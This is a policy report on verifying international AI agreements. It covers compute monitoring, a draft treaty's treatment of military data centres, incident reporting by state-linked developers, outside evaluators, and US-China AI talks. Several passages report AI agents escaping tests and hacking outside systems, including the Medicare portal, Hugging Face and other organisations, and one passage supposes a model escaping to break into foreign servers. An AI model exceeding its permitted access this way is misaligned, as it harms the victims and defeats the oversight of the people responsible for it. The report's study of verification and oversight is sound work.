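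At the speeds in the example, a group of 128 chips would perform about 4 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, and would need more than seven months to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10^24 operations. The military could therefore keep running finished models in secret, and inspectors would still have some assurance that the 30,000 chips were not training one large model.

Limits on fast connections between chips could provide less assurance as engineers find ways to train with less communication. Modern training also includes long phases in which a model generates answers and learns from the results, which look partly like ordinary use. Some military work would need fast connections between thousands of chips, so a government might reject the limits for reasons unrelated to AI training.

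Another group of proposals would record traffic without revealing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a process with three main steps:

1. Equipment at the data centre's boundary captures everything that enters or leaves.
2. It turns the data into short codes called hashes and records the time. Nobody can practically work out the data from a hash, but changing the data changes the hash.
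3. If a verifier later asks, the operator must show that its declared work matches the recorded hashes.

Verifiers would not need to check every record. If 5% of the records were false and a verifier picked 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record would be about 95%. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses random sampling for this reason. It describes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres. Several independent computers would repeat the sampled work.

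These designs suit confidential commercial work better than secret military work. The hashes reveal nothing, but checking them requires rerunning the original work on computers that both sides trust. A company might accept that if the machines erased their memory afterwards, but an intelligence agency would probably not put its data on a machine that a rival had helped to build. Records from the other 70,000 chips could still help to show that the commercial part of the site was not assisting the secret part, though they would not reveal a data centre that the state had never declared.

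### Satellites and interviews

Satellites can find large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, and may fail below that. If the government moved its 30,000 secret chips to a separate building, satellites would probably find that building. But 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days, so some sites that satellites might miss are large enough to matter. Satellites add little at a mixed-use site, because satellite images cannot show which chips in a building are secret.

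Sales records and other documents can fill some of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the data centres of only 15%. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence agency could presumably do better.

Interviews can reveal things that sensors can't measure, such as what a project's staff were trying to build. The number of people to interview may be manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. At a secret site, however, an engineer who answered an inspector's question could be committing a crime. To avoid this, domestic law could allow cleared staff to answer a short list of questions, such as whether they had worked on a training run above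 the limit.

Whistleblowers face the same legal risk. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid governments to prosecute them and would offer them asylum abroad. But it would also let officials from a researcher's own country supervise interviews, which could discourage the researcher from admitting anything. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews because a determined government could block other ways of contacting inspectors.

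### Which methods are ready?

| Method | What it could show about a secret hall | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras at the doors | Maximum computing power | Usable now, with access |
| Electricity meters | Rough amount of computing | Meters exist, but estimates are imprecise |
| Detailed power readings | Whether the work resembles training | Experimental |
| Network limits | That one large training run is impractical | Close to existing technology |
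| Hashed traffic records | Whether declared work matches the traffic | Needs development and trusted computers |
| Monitoring built into chips | What the chips are running | Needs years of development |
| Satellites | Location of large sites | In use |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Purpose and history of a project | Usable now, with uncertain reliability |

Monitoring built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but insecure chips might need to be replaced first. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop monitoring that could withstand discreet cheating by a capable state. Manufacturers would then need more time to build new chips or adapt old ones.

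Inspections need many people, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes them as deployable today. It notes that periodic visits cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an earlier proposal for a much stricter standard, which would add destructive tests on hardware samples and constant monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed that standard did not yet consider it feasible.

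Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. This may prove true first for commercial data centres. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology, but such access is hardest to arrange at a military site. Secret sites therefore depend most on remote and automated methods, several of which are among the least developed.

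Koopmanschap and Barten point to cutting the power as a cruder fallback. If inspectors cannot establish what a declared data centre is doing, they can at least confirm that it is off. The paper assesses only technical feasibility, not law or sovereignty, so it does not consider whether a government would switch off a military data centre because foreign inspectors had doubts about its use.

### How one draft treaty treats military data centres

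The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has no military exemption. Under it, the 30,000-chip hall would have to be in a declared site, and its training runs would face the same limits and reviews as a private developer's.

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues let the technical body rely more on automated methods at sensitive sites and give foreign inspectors less physical access (Article VII). Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that other countries may find special treatment unfair. They still think inspectors must be able to confirm that these sites are not doing dangerous AI work.

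If the technical body decides that its methods cannot provide enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. This rule gives a government a reason to accept better monitoring, since it would otherwise lose the use of the chips. With today's technology, the rule could also shut down much legitimate military computing, which would make the treaty much harder to sign.

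The United States and China could probably avoid the rule. They would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. A challenge inspection would need the consent of both, after which the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own military data centre, but a country outside the council could not.

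Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as politically realistic and expect each power to rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies. The other side would also learn something from a veto. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a treaty can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a country that refuses access is hiding something. That presumption would be harder to defend under the MIRI draft, because a country that vetoed an inspection would be using a right the treaty had given it.

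## Who reports on a developer that its regulator owns or depends on?

The developer usually makes the first report about itself, and its government then decides what to tell other countries. A government that owns the developer, or relies on it for military work, has reasons to delay the report or leave things out. In the United States, publicly owned plants break environmental rules slightly more often than private ones and are less likely to pay fines. But private companies conceal problems too, and in one well-documented AI incident in 2026, the company caused most of the delay.

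### One report, from developer to agency

Suppose a model escapes from an internal test and breaks into a foreign company's servers, and an international agreement requires the state to report it. An engineer notices strange entries in the logs, and the developer's security team works out what happened. Managers and lawyers decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. The national authority checks the developer's report and writes the state's report. The international agency can then ask questions, as the IAEA does when a plant's uranium accounts do not balance.

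| Step | If the state owns the developer | If the military depends on it | If the work is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides whether to report | Managers may fear embarrassing the minister who appointed them | A fault could cost the developer its contract | Staff may need permission to tell a civilian official |
| National authority checks the report | The official may answer to the same minister | The defence ministry may oppose suspending the model | The official may lack clearance to read the logs |
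| State writes to the agency | The report admits the state's own fault | The report could tell a rival about weaknesses in the army's model | Security officers may remove details |
| Agency asks questions | One government answers for both developer and authority | The government may keep using the model while it answers | Inspectors may never see the original logs |

Security officers can make a report useless without adding anything false. For example, the developer might write that on 3 May its model, while doing a task for the army, found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to enter the company's network. After security officers edited the report, the agency might read only that a test system made an unauthorised connection in May. It would not learn that the model could find such flaws by itself, which may be what other countries most need to know.

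Some delay is reasonable because first accounts of an incident are often wrong, and describing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. A private developer with no government ties may also stay quiet to protect its reputation or share price, but the national authority has less reason to accept its silence.

### Would a government act against its own company?

A government may hesitate to regulate a company in which it holds shares. In The Wire China, Angela Huyue Zhang calls this a conflict of interest and thinks it could affect decisions on safety, competition and content. She also warns that such companies could become too big to fail.

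The 5% stake in OpenAI under discussion in July was worth about $42.6 billion, so a safety order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government about $4.3 billion on paper. Fines also work less well on a company with a public owner. If a government fines a laboratory that it owns outright, the money only moves from one public account to another.

However, a state shareholder may see more of a developer than an outside regulator does. A government-appointed director can read board papers and hear about an incident before the company decides whether to report it. The state's 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary gave a board seat to an official from China's internet regulator.

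Whether a government learns more about a developer by owning part of it depends on the terms of the stake. The US government's shares in Intel came with no special access to information. Even if a government fund receives board papers, its director may owe the company confidentiality, and the fund may have no duty to tell the safety regulator. A government that does learn more still has a financial reason to keep quiet about it.

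Military dependence on a model can create a similar conflict even if the state owns no shares in the developer. If the regulator suspended a model that a defence ministry's analysts use every day, the ministry would lose access to it. But the ministry also has a strong interest in learning about faults that could endanger its operations, so it might demand a full report for itself while opposing the release of one to foreigners.

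### Public and private polluters in the United States

Nobody has yet measured how regulators treat state-owned AI developers. The closest large comparison is *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016), which covers two American laws, one on air pollution and one on drinking water. The sample included 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Public bodies owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

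Konisky and Teodoro expected public bodies to break the rules more often than private firms. A private firm can often pass the cost of cleaner equipment to its customers, while a public manager may have to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Regulators also have weaker threats against public bodies, since they can hardly close a town's only water supply. Public bodies may also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal battles over a dam but won an exemption from Congress.

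The study compared public and private facilities after adjusting for features such as size, local income, state and year. It found the following differences.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air-pollution rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
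| Failures to test water or report results properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages may make the differences look larger than they are. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals were breaking air rules in a given year, and public ownership raised the probability of a violation by roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter, the gap in air violations was no longer statistically significant.

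The testing and reporting failures are the most relevant to an AI agreement. A utility's water may be dirty because its river is dirty, but late or missing tests are mostly the management's fault. The gap between public and private utilities was also largest for these failures.

However, the regulators in the study seldom owned the facilities they regulated. Federal and state agencies enforced the two laws, while local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and about 95% of the public utilities. The study therefore tests whether governments go easier on other governments, which is not quite the same as going easier on themselves. Another difference is that a national AI laboratory with a minister's support may find it easier to pay for safety work than a small town does.

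The data were also incomplete. A federal audit in 2011 found that states were not reporting all water violations to the national regulator. Konisky and Teodoro assumed that these omissions were random, but thought that any bias would probably hide violations by public utilities, in which case the true gap would be larger.

### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Although the Soviet state owned the Chernobyl nuclear plant and controlled its safety regulator, the government did not at first get accurate information about the accident there. After a reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, the plant's first reports to Moscow gave radiation readings that were far too low, partly because the instruments could not register higher levels.

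Officials evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon, but they did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, more than 1,000 km away, detected radioactive contamination on a colleague's shoes. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion.

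Governments responded by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, and it took effect a month later. A state must "forthwith" notify other countries, directly or through the IAEA, if a release of radioactive material could affect their safety. The duty covers the state's own facilities and those of companies under its jurisdiction. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states said they would report them.

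The convention has no inspectors, and the state where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. A large group of scientists later concluded that it had probably come from Mayak, a Russian state nuclear site, but Russia denied any accident there. The levels over most of Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

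An AI agreement could copy the convention's equal treatment of public and private operators, but it could not rely on incidents being detected from abroad, as happened at Forsmark, because many AI incidents leave no trace in other countries. When a model breaks into someone else's computers, the victim may find evidence in its own logs, but only the developer would see a dangerous result inside a closed test.

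### Tokyo Electric's inspection records

Tokyo Electric Power was a private company when it admitted in August 2002 that it had falsified inspection records at three nuclear plants. The false records went back to the 1980s, and some hid cracks in the steel structures around reactor cores. The company's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

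Two years earlier, in 2000, Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected the reactors for General Electric, had told Japanese government officials that Tokyo Electric was hiding damage. The officials asked Tokyo Electric to investigate itself and gave it Sugaoka's name. The nuclear regulator belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, so the regulator had a conflict of interest even though the state did not own Tokyo Electric.

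The Soviet government hid the Chernobyl accident for days, while Tokyo Electric hid defects for years. The two cases suggest that a regulator's independence from the industry matters under both state and private ownership, but they cannot establish which form of ownership is worse.

In 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, Japan took majority control of Tokyo Electric and set up a separate nuclear regulator. From April 2021 to December 2023, the regulator barred the company from moving fuel at its largest plant because of security failures, which prevented a restart. A regulator can therefore act against a company that its own government controls, at least when the regulator has enough legal independence.

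### The Medicare breach

In November 2026, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the June breach of the country's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these messages, which give an unusually detailed timeline of an AI incident report.

An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

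OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, so OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days of delay.

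OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*, 2026). The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before Canberra was ready.

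There is no public evidence that OpenAI's military contracts or its talks about an American government stake affected the timing. Most of the delay can be explained by a private company searching its own records slowly and then wanting a complete account. A reporting deadline that started only when a company discovered an incident would not have shortened the first 54 days.

### The European Commission's questions

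The European Commission owns no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, so it lacks the conflict of interest that worries Zhang. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". But the law does not make clear how bad an incident must be before it has to be reported, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

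OpenAI reported that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. But by mid-September it had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt. It also had not reported that its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

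Even a more serious incident might escape the reporting duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) says that the Hugging Face hack was reportable, but that similar incidents in future may not be.

The Commission was discussing the summer's hacks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models broke into three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any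 organisations in the EU.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, and fines could reach 3% of yearly sales.

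So the Commission has not acted quickly, even though it is independent of the developer. It relies on the companies for most of its information, and it has had powers to enforce these rules only since 2 August. It can at least follow up when a company answers poorly, which a national authority under the same minister as the developer might avoid doing.

### Reporting duties in China and the United States

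Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, most companies that run networks must report a sufficiently serious cyber incident, such as a leak of data on more than a million people, to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. The company must also send a fuller analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

Older rules add to these duties. The 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to report illegal content that its service produces. Rules from 2021 require a company to tell the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about a security flaw in its own product. They also forbid anyone who finds an undisclosed flaw from sharing it with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese model found such a flaw during a test, its developer might be unable to tell an international agency without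 Beijing's permission.

None of these rules clearly requires a developer to report a dangerous ability or a near miss inside a closed test. Under China's system, the Chinese government would probably learn of a major breach faster than OpenAI's email reached Canberra, but others would not necessarily be told.

The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident mainly when it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach probably would not have qualified. California also exempts the reports from its public records law. Neither the Chinese nor the Californian rules require the government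 to tell other countries what it learns.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can give a foreign government a second account of a developer. METR, an American non-profit, tests frontier models with their developers' permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

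METR has also disagreed with a developer in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on risks from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

METR's next review of Anthropic lasted 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR saw internal data on performance, staffing and computing power, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

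Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could still give its main conclusions. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore knew what kind of evidence was missing but could not check it.

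The arrangement still produced a finding that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Inspectors under a treaty would face stronger objections than Anthropic's concern about information reaching competitors, because a government would want to keep information from a rival state whose citizens might be among the inspectors. A government that owned the developer could also keep the whole review secret, including the fact that it had removed evidence. An evaluator's right to disclose redactions would do little unless the treaty protected that right from both the host government and the developer.

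### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a developer has kept from its evaluators. Sugaoka's warning eventually exposed Tokyo Electric, and defectors exposed Biopreparat. But one employee usually sees only part of a project, and may be mistaken or have a grievance. An agency would need records or other witnesses to support an employee's account before it accused a government.

Whistleblowers also need a safe way to report. California's law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to state or federal authorities, and the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for reports in November 2025. Neither arrangement gives anyone the right to hand classified material to an international agency.

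Public health offers a way to use unofficial reports without treating them as proof. Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization (WHO) may act on information from sources other than governments and ask the country concerned to verify it. The country must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China noticed a statement about pneumonia cases on a Wuhan health authority's website. It asked the national government for information the next day and received some on 3 January. The same day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had privately warned colleagues about the disease.

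## Would agreements be easier to trust if governments ran the developers?

Government control would probably not make agreements easier to trust unless inspectors could check the developers directly. A government that ran its country's frontier developers could order them to obey an agreement, and inspectors would have fewer organisations to watch. But other governments could no longer rely on many of the people who might reveal cheating, such as judges, journalists, employees and competitors. The US and Chinese governments already suspect each other's developers of serving the state, and a government takeover would strengthen that suspicion.

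### The case for government control

The idea has some official support in the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how such a project could work without judging whether it would be wise. The government might not need to buy any company. It could use the Defense Production Act to contract developers for its own project and to control the supply of computing power, so that nobody else could train a frontier model. Experts disagree about whether it could do this without involving Congress or the courts.

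State-run developers would appeal to a treaty partner mainly because the government would control them. A government with private developers has to pass a law, defend it in court and then check companies that may have something to hide. This can delay compliance, as when the United States submitted its industrial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention three years late. If it ran its AI developers, it could order them to follow a treaty limit on the day the treaty took effect.

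A single project would also be easier to inspect. Inspectors would have one register of chips to check and one organisation's staff to interview, instead of several companies with their own lawyers and cloud suppliers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, suggests that merging Western developers might reduce racing among them, which could ease the pressure to skip safety work. Ordinary regulation could achieve some of this without a merger.

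Security is another argument for a government project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. Theft matters to an agreement because a country that steals a model gains its capabilities without the training run that inspectors look for. A single project would give thieves fewer ways in, but it would also be a more valuable target.

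Arms control offers some support for the view that agreements can work when governments run the developers. The American and Soviet governments controlled all the missiles covered by their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons, and they still destroyed almost 2,700 of them. But inspectors could count those missiles, so they did not need anyone inside the Soviet programme to reveal cheating. Inspectors could check a limit on the number of AI chips in a fairly similar way, but a limit on what developers do with the chips would depend more on records and witnesses.

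### What other governments would stop seeing

A national project would probably classify much of its research, and its staff could go to prison for discussing it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a related problem in a scenario where countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The threats work only if security is strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see how far each project has got. An agreement faces the same trade-off, because the measures that stop a spy from stealing a model also stop the spy from noticing a forbidden training run.

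Barnett and Scher also compare a US National Project with a "Light-Touch" world, in which private companies continue to lead with little government intervention. The table gives their ratings of four risks.

| Risk | US National Project | Light-Touch |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI | High | High |
| Criminals or terrorists misuse AI | Low | High |
| War between great powers | High | Medium |
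| Lasting harmful political conditions, such as a global dictatorship | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher think a National Project could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of dangerous models. They list an arms race and broken international norms as its drawbacks. These are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett and Scher favour a third option, an international halt. The National Project they describe also seeks control over AI worldwide. A government project that accepted treaty limits and inspections might carry a lower risk of war, but it would have to convince its rivals that it was that kind of project.

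Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a faster American project might widen the lead over China so much that the race became less intense, or might prompt China to speed up. They are unsure which is more likely.

Government control would also remove independent sources of information about developers. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's military contract comes from the company's lawsuit against the government. Auditors such as METR can publish criticism of a private developer, and a competitor or cloud supplier may report a problem that the developer would rather not disclose. A single state project would have no domestic competitor, and it could keep audits and lawsuits secret.

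Journalists would have a harder job, though they sometimes expose secret government work. In September 2026 CNN reported that an American military analyst's chatbot had wrongly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. According to 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site, special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst spotted the mistake. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. The incident had happened in the spring, and the public learned of it months later, only because insiders talked.

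Forethought tentatively concludes that merging Western AI projects would be bad overall because it would concentrate too much power, but stresses that the answer is very unclear. This concern also applies to treaties, because if one government office controlled the most capable AI, domestic critics would have less power to make that office keep an international promise.

A government project could be designed to preserve some checks. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts that could block new training runs. Employees could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and a separate team would estimate the risks at each stage. For urgent warnings, the project could copy CRITIC, an American intelligence system that cut the delivery time for critical messages to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour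 in its first year.

These measures would help American leaders learn what their own project was doing. They would reassure Beijing only if Chinese officials or international inspectors could see the results, but the board's findings would probably be secret. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to develop technology for verifying international agreements, which could reassure a rival more than another internal committee would.

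Governments could instead build advanced AI together, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. Each member could place its own staff inside the project, which would replace some of the lost witnesses. But every member would have to share secrets it now guards, and the United States and China do not trust each other nearly that much.

### How much is a clean report worth?

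A calculation shows why independent witnesses matter. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20% chance that a country is cheating on an agreement. If the country is cheating, an independent reporter would reveal it 70% of the time, and a state-controlled reporter 20% of the time. Neither ever accuses an honest country. The table applies these invented figures to 100 cases.

| | Independent reporter | State-controlled reporter |
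|---|---|---|
| Cases with cheating | 20 | 20 |
| Cheating revealed | 14 | 4 |
| Cheating hidden behind a clean report | 6 | 16 |
| Honest cases, all with clean reports | 80 | 80 |
| All clean reports | 86 | 96 |
| Chance of cheating after a clean report | 6 ÷ 86 = 7% | 16 ÷ 96 = 17% |

A clean report from the independent reporter cuts the suspected chance of cheating by almost two-thirds. A clean report from the state-controlled reporter barely changes it, because that reporter would usually issue one whether or not the country was cheating.

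Konisky and Teodoro found that public water utilities had more testing and reporting failures than private ones, which gives some reason to expect a difference between state and private developers, but not one as large as assumed here. Private ownership does not guarantee that outsiders will learn of cheating 70% of the time, as Tokyo Electric's decades of false records show. In China, where employees and journalists have less freedom to speak, outsiders might learn of cheating by a private developer only 30% of the time. A clean report would then leave a 15% chance of cheating, compared with 17% under state control. By this measure, outsiders would lose much more information from a government takeover in the United States than from one in China.

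The model starts with a 20% chance of cheating in both cases, which leaves out the best argument for government control. If a government could prevent developers from cheating behind its back, the starting figure would be lower. It would have to fall to about 8.6% for a clean state-controlled report to be as reassuring as a clean independent one. That is possible if most of the danger comes from disobedient companies, but much less likely if the rival mainly fears that the government itself will cheat. A project with military aims might raise the starting figure. At 30%, a clean state-controlled report would leave a 26% chance of cheating.

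The model also leaves out deterrence. A government that expects a 70% chance of exposure may decide not to cheat, so independent reporters can lower the starting probability of cheating as well as improve the reports.

Several reporters are better than one only if some might still reveal cheating when others don't. A second reporter, independent of the first and with the same 70% chance of revealing cheating, would reduce the remaining risk from 7% to about 2%. Ten state-controlled reporters might be no better than one if a single order could silence them all.

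The calculation also leaves out false accusations. If the independent reporter wrongly accused 5% of honest countries, 4 of its 18 accusations would be false. Its clean reports would be almost as reassuring as before, but governments would need a way to investigate accusations before acting on them.

Inspectors would also take their own measurements. If these caught half of the cheating that each reporter missed, the remaining risk would fall to about 4% with the independent reporter and 9% with the state-controlled one. Better measurement could therefore make up for some of the witnesses lost under state control.

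### How Washington and Beijing see each other's developers

American officials often discuss Chinese developers as part of a national challenge. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two months earlier, according to 虎嗅网, three American government bodies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Companies may copy a competitor for commercial reasons, so the accusation alone would not show that Beijing directed these six.

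Bessent's remark could also support Chinese suspicions, since it gives private American laboratories a role in national defence. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its intelligence work have already fed those suspicions among Chinese analysts, though the essay does not name them. It adds that Chinese observers may take American executives' comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons as signs of the US government's intentions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made that interpretation easier by arguing that democracies should use advanced AI to keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals.

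Chinese state television has presented American companies and the military as close, without calling the companies state bodies. *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, said that almost all the leading technology chiefs had attended a White House lunch on 29 September, with Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang seated beside Trump. It then described Pete Hegseth's plan for an "AI-first" military and the mistake over the cargo ship. A viewer could easily conclude that the companies and the Pentagon were working on one project, but the report's evidence shows only that they were cooperating.

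Other Chinese writers emphasize misunderstanding more. A commentary from China Economic Net, a state-run news site, argued in October that the two countries should use their AI dialogue to reduce misjudgements and warned that guarding against each other would raise costs for both. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) welcomed the May summit for making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Both are close to Beijing's official position, so they are better evidence of what China wants to tell Washington than of what its security agencies believe.

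Each side's suspicion has some basis, since the governments of the United States and China can both direct private developers in a crisis. But the suspicion also makes ordinary cooperation between government and companies look sinister. If the United States did create a national project, Chinese analysts would no longer have to infer that one existed from routine contact such as lunches and contracts.

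### The US-China talks in December 2026

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to resume AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. By early December, the two governments had agreed to a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but not to inspections or limits on training.

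Former American officials thought that discussing AI safety with China would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials could learn about American AI in the same way, but each side also has a reason to say little.

At a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The two sides did not discuss American chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel.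 CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but said the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications.

It is unclear whether the incident channel is working. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, said in the Chinese television report that he understood it had already started. A week earlier, 虎嗅网 had described it as still a concept. The commentary said the two sides had not settled who decides when an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China did not want one side to define this alone. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) said public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

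The channel has the same weakness as the state-controlled reporter in the calculation. Each government would report incidents in its own country, and the other side would have no agreed right to check those reports. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding when both sides wanted to avoid one, but a lack of alerts would be weak evidence that neither country was hiding something.

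Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could eventually help inspectors, because the two governments would at least agree on what a test result meant. It is not publicly clear whether officials held the separate AI session planned for November.

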